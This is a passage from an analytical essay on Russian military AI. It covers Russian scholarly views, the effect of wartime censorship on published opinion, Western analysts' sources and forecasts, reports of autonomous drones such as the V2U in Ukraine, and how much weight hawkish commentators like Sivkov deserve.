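The comparison with China supports that verdict. Chinese scholars expect people and AI to command together in a "hybrid intelligence" and foresee very different military units. Russian scholars give AI a supporting role in command, look less far ahead and see AI more as a threat. Many expect autonomous combat robots to take another 10 to 15 years to develop, and they usually reject android soldiers, so Knutov's view of androids is unusual among scholars. Puranen and Kukkola also found that Russians hardly discuss what AI means for military organisation. Pukhov and Baluyevsky discuss organisation at length, but they attribute organisational change to drones and networks.

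### What published opinion can and cannot show

Wartime law limits what any of these people can write. Since March 2022, spreading "knowingly false" information about the Russian armed forces has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The law's effect on a particular article is hard to prove, but some of the texts have odd omissions. Burenok bases his whole argument on the war in Ukraine but calls it "modern combat operations" and doesn't name the country in his main text. Pukhov and Baluyevsky cite DeepState, a Ukrainian source, to describe Russia's new infantry tactics, even though Baluyevsky used to run the Russian General Staff. In an article published in June 2022, when Russia was already fighting a large-scale war in Ukraine, Serzhantov and his colleagues wrote that military experts agreed such wars were unlikely before 2030.

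Officers depend on the ministry for promotion, its institutes depend on it for research money, and developers hope to sell it their products, so they also have little to gain by writing that AI is overrated. Lipova notes that all such weapons projects proceed in the strictest secrecy, which makes it hard to judge how advanced they are.

Criticism therefore deserves more weight than praise. In September 2026 the state broadcaster RT quoted experts who called Russia's results with AI drones outstanding, but their praise alone proved little. The article started from better evidence, a statement by Sergei Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, that Russia was ahead in using neural networks in drones and already had autonomous ones. Likewise, Burenok's attack on crewed weapons and the warning about Russian computing power are probably sincere, because flattery would have been safer. They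 show that the censors tolerate harsh technical criticism as long as it does not question the war.

The views of Russian military scholars, even when sincere, are not policy. Puranen and Kukkola observe that while scholars wrote about futuristic wars, the military went on planning for high-tech limited wars and nuclear deterrence.

### Sivkov among the experts

Specialists on military AI do not seem to use Sivkov's work. He does not appear in the references of Burenok's 2025 article, in Lipova's account of Russian experts, or in Puranen and Kukkola's account of the seven assumptions. Gnatik's 22 references include a 2018 VPK article on "iron contract soldiers", so scholars read the weekly, but none is by Sivkov. These lists are short, and his absence from them suggests only that he has little influence, not that his views are atypical.

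Burenok sees machines largely replacing soldiers, while Pukhov and Baluyevsky still see a role for assault infantry. Views on the decision to kill range from Gnatik's fear that humans will lose their part in it to Lipatov's optimistic forecast that AI will soon direct combat alone. Sivkov has no known position on either question.

Sivkov's reasoning in his 2015 article about how to answer a stronger rival is less eccentric than his choice of targets. Serzhantov and his colleagues also look for an advanced enemy's weak point. They argue that a more complex command system has more vulnerable elements, and that destroying these achieves the goal. However, they would attack a military network, whereas Sivkov would attack the Yellowstone volcano. Burenok leaves the strategic nuclear forces as they are and concentrates on conventional ones. Pukhov and Baluyevsky warn that better computing could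 improve missile defences enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. If they are right, a plan that depends on a single warhead reaching Yellowstone will become less credible as AI improves.

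## How Western analysts read Russian military AI

Western analysts learn about Russian military AI mostly by reading what Russians publish, and since 2022 Russians have published much less. Samuel Bendett's work shows the strengths and limits of this method. He is an adviser at CNA, an American non-profit that does defence research, and he has written about Russian drones and robots long enough for a war to test some of his forecasts.

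### What the analysts read

In *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Bendett tells an online audience that all his information is public and comes from Russian-language media. CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024) describes his sources in more detail, including official statements and the writing of serving and retired officers, scientists and academics. He also singles out two defence ministry documents: a classified robotics programme from 2014, whose contents he has to infer, and a July 2022 concept for weapons that use AI, which became public at the United Nations in March 2023.

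Sivkov fits Bendett's description of a source, but so do a great many other people.

Bendett also co-wrote the broadest Western survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021). He and seven colleagues spent a year mapping the field for the Pentagon's AI centre. Their chapter on the armed forces relied more on Russian news reports than the one on the government, which could use official documents. They warned that many people who speak and write about AI may not understand it, and they asked CNA's AI specialists to help them judge the technical claims.

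By late 2025 this kind of research had become much harder. Bendett told Jacobsen, in *How Ukraine Became the World’s Most Recorded War*, that he sometimes had to use a VPN or semi-restricted sources to find anything new. He called recent Russian academic papers on military AI "generally superficial". Three-quarters of such a paper might summarise or translate Western sources on American and NATO programmes. He had also heard nothing more about the ministry's AI centre since its announcement in 2022.

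Russian writers depend on Western sources, so a Western analyst who finds a prediction in a Russian journal may be reading one that originated in the United States. Edmonds and colleagues had already noticed, for example, that Russians who thought fully autonomous weapons were inevitable seemed to get the idea partly from what they believed the United States and China intended.

Where Russian sources give no information, Bendett assumes that if Ukraine is using AI to sort battlefield data, Russia must be too. The assumption is reasonable because Russian officials said before 2022 that they wanted to use AI this way, but it doesn't show how well Russia is doing it.

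### Bendett's forecast and the war

Bendett (2018), in *Russia Is Poised To Surprise The US In Battlefield Robotics*, argued that Russia trailed the West in microelectronics and control systems but might be edging ahead in testing unmanned weapons and working out how to use them. He attributed this possible lead mainly to politics: the defence minister had a direct line to the president, a very small circle made the final decisions, and the defence budget was stable. The US Army planned to proceed slowly and use ground robots chiefly to support its soldiers, while Russia was testing armed ones, some the size of a tank, to fight alongside or ahead of its troops.

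Bendett wrote that the United States still led in many, if not all, advanced technologies. He also reported that Russians disagreed about autonomy. Some military experts argued that nobody could fully guarantee that a machine would not suddenly act on its own. The director of a company that makes ground robots spoke of preventing them from "rebelling" because of programming errors. Bendett thought a consensus was emerging that a human would take part in the decision to fire, at least in the near future.

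Russia's campaign in Syria seemed to support his forecast. In his 2020 talk he said that Russian drones had flown more sorties there than crewed aircraft, and that the ministry by then had over 2,000 drones, up from fewer than 200 in 2012 and 2013. Russia did gain experience in Syria, but mostly in reconnaissance and directing fire against opponents much weaker than Ukraine's army.

The invasion of Ukraine changed Bendett's view. In a 2022 article, *Where Are Russia's Drones?*, he found little evidence of the skill with unmanned aircraft that the Russians had worked hard to acquire. In another, *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Boom May Not Survive the War*, he argued that sanctions and the departure of specialists had done massive damage to the high-tech economy, with effects that might last for years. He had based his earlier judgements on programmes, exercises and a small war, but the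 systems he had described were hard to find once Russia was fighting a capable army.

By 2024 he was cautioning more generally that the war had often shown a significant gap between Russian statements about military capabilities and the reality, and that the same was probably true of AI. He found it hard even to establish whether the ministry had used AI weapons in Ukraine. In late 2025 he told Jacobsen that nobody before 2022 had anticipated this kind of war. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, had barely figured in Russian planning.

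Parts of the 2018 argument have held up better than others. Ground robots in Ukraine mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, and they have not led tank-style assaults. But Bendett also noticed that Russian drones were smaller, simpler and cheaper than American ones, so commanders could afford to lose them. In 2024 Russia surprised Ukraine by being the first to field cheap drones that receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, which electronic jamming cannot block. Ukraine soon copied them.

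His warning about the AI sector was half right. Russia still trails the United States and China, as he predicted again in 2024, but the sector did not collapse. In work published by CNAS, he also warned that weakness could make Russia more dangerous, because a government that feels it is falling behind may take greater risks with AI to keep up.

### Motives, capacity and autonomy

In *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, Nadibaidze (2022) found that Russia's interest in military AI comes from more than a wish to win a technological race, the explanation many Western accounts give. Russia has a very long border to guard, a shrinking supply of soldiers and a much smaller defence budget than the United States. Its leaders also see advanced technology as part of being a great power, and AI as a successor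 to the space programme and nuclear weapons.

This concern with status helps explain why the state publicised robots that were far from ready for war. In 2021 the prototypes FEDOR and Marker appeared on Russian postage stamps.

Nadibaidze also noticed that Russian officials told different audiences different things. Diplomats told the UN that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist, while Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, announced at home in 2021 that Russia had begun producing robots able to fight by themselves. An analyst who quoted only one of these statements would misrepresent Russian policy.

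Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, wrote that Moscow hopes AI will quickly make up for its weakness in conventional forces and fears that its rivals will develop it first and leave Russia exposed. She doubted that Russia could adopt military AI widely in the short or medium term, citing corruption, bureaucracy, unpredictable funding, the loss of specialists and restricted access to foreign technology. Russia was also copying the American practice of linking civilian and military research without the legal and economic conditions that had made it work. Even so, she thought dismissing Russia's ambitions would be a mistake.

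The capability findings in these studies are now out of date. When Nadibaidze wrote, most Russian unmanned vehicles were still in development, and those in service were remote-controlled. Marcinek and Han noted that Russia's first armed drone had entered service only in late 2020 and that Russia lagged behind the United States, Israel and China. Since then Russia has set up its Unmanned Systems Forces and begun to supply units with self-guiding drones. The weaknesses Zysk listed remain, but they probably hinder Russia more in making chips and large AI models than in making drones with imported processors.

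Analysts differ most over how much autonomy the Russian military would give its machines. Edmonds and colleagues found officials who insisted that humans must always be in control and others who predicted complete autonomy. Putin said AI systems should be "faithful assistants", while the head of the General Staff Academy considered greater autonomy inevitable. Nobody they read explained where human control would end. Marcinek and Han did not rule out full autonomy, and Zysk expected ethical limits to have little effect. Bendett found in 2024 that Russian military writers wanted humans firmly involved for now but expected machines to replace them eventually.

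These findings differ mainly over how long the restraint will last. The best test of that is whether Russia uses weapons that choose their own targets.

### Drones at the front

By June 2025 there was some evidence that Russia was using AI drones on the battlefield. But neither Russia nor Ukraine was yet using them in large numbers, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that follows the fighting closely. Most of the Russian "AI drones" it described could only lock on to a target that an operator had picked.

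Automatic targeting often failed. Russia began using image recognition on the Lancet-3 attack drone in 2023, and footage from January 2024 shows one locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. Ukrainian drone makers had similar problems, and one said that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones because they were simpler and already worked. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light drone that can complete an attack despite jamming once an operator has chosen the target.

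The institute also described a more advanced Russian drone, which a Ukrainian specialist had seen flying in a group of six on 18 May 2025. It carried a 3-kilogram warhead up to 80 kilometres and navigated by comparing the terrain below with stored images. The drones had wings of different colours so that they could recognise one another. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. The drone reportedly detected, classified and selected targets itself and needed no operator to approve the strike.

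If these reports are correct, this drone is an autonomous weapon in the full sense. It is probably the V2U, which Bendett discussed with Jacobsen. Bendett said that Russia does not publicly acknowledge the V2U, that outsiders know about it mainly from Ukrainian sources, and that it reportedly would not work without chips from the American company Nvidia.

The V2U drone shows the limits of relying on Russian statements. Russian officials kept saying that humans would make the decision to kill, and analysts reported this accurately. But Russian forces were apparently testing the V2U, which made that decision itself, while Russia announced no change in doctrine.

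The Institute for the Study of War expected progress to be slow, partly because Russia had no equivalent of Delta, the Ukrainian system that combines reports from drones, satellites and scouts and supplies data for training AI. Russia has since partly made up for this with the defence ministry's Svod system. The institute also thought that the Kremlin's attempts to control volunteer drone makers could discourage invention. CSIS, writing after the summer of 2025, likewise found that front-line drones were becoming autonomous only gradually.

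In September 2026 Beskrestnov said that Russia was ahead in AI drones. His statement deserves weight because a Ukrainian official has no reason to flatter Russia, though he may have wanted to push Kyiv into spending more on its own drones. He was also comparing Russia with Ukraine, and Russia could be ahead of Ukraine even if only a small share of its drones chose their own targets. But if he is right, Russia went from trials to a lead in only about fifteen months, and the institute's verdict of June 2025 is out of date.

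### Who cites Sivkov

Edmonds and colleagues cite neither Sivkov nor the weekly VPK in their 24 pages of references. One entry, an article about the Poseidon nuclear torpedo, is labeled "VPK.ru", but its link leads to a different website from the weekly's.

Nadibaidze uses articles from VPK but does not cite Sivkov. She cites Vasily Burenok's 2016 article on drones and Vitaly Shpikerman's 2020 article on robots that could help a ship's captain make decisions faster. She also draws on Bytyev and Smirnova's 2019 article, which argues that Russia should concentrate on a few key trends instead of trying to catch up in everything.

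Both studies also cite the 2018 article on "smart weapons" by Burenok and two RARAN officials. Western specialists therefore read the weekly that published Sivkov and the work of his academy's members. Neither study draws on Sivkov himself, most likely because he wrote little or nothing about military AI that they could use.

Sivkov's absence from the two studies reflects how much attention Western analysts pay him and doesn't show how much influence he has in Moscow. A Russian general could follow his advice without American studies citing him. Two studies are also a small sample, and a Western book on Russian nuclear threats might well cite his Yellowstone article.

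The footnotes also show how a few writers can come to look like many. Edmonds and colleagues attribute some claims in the 2018 article to "the Russian Rocket Forces Academy", apparently meaning RARAN, although the article had three named authors. Nadibaidze writes that "many commentators" consider drones one of the most promising uses of AI, but her note cites two articles, both by Burenok. This does little harm here, because Burenok is a serious specialist and other Russians do share his view of drones. The same habit could lead readers to mistake a provocative columnist's opinion for national doctrine.

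### Hawkish commentators as evidence

Hawkish commentators are still worth reading. The most important Russian programmes are secret and officials choose their words carefully, so a retired officer with a column may say openly what serving officers only say in private. The government may also let him float an idea to see how people react. He can also reveal what Russians fear. Edmonds and colleagues found that Russian security officials worry about a crippling surprise attack and believe that the United States wants to keep Russia weak. A columnist who writes about those fears every week shows how they reach the public. Such commentary has become more useful to analysts as official publications have become scarce.

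A trial balloon looks exactly like a private opinion on the day it appears. Even a statement from a member of Putin's inner circle can be a poor guide to policy, and a columnist's hints deserve much less trust. In April 2019 Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of Russia's Security Council, called for rules on the military use of AI, and Bendett asked in the title of an article whether Russia had just conceded the need for regulation. Russia went on voting against UN resolutions on the subject.

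Foreign editors make matters worse by choosing the most shocking articles, as the coverage of Sivkov's Yellowstone article showed. Commentators are also unreliable on what Russian weapons can do, as even Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, was.

A hawkish article is decent evidence of fears and of what the authorities allow people to say, but weak evidence of plans. To show that it anticipated policy, an analyst would need a later decree, budget or weapon that matched it. The analyst would also have to count the author's ideas that came to nothing, because someone who publishes bold proposals for years will sometimes be right by chance.
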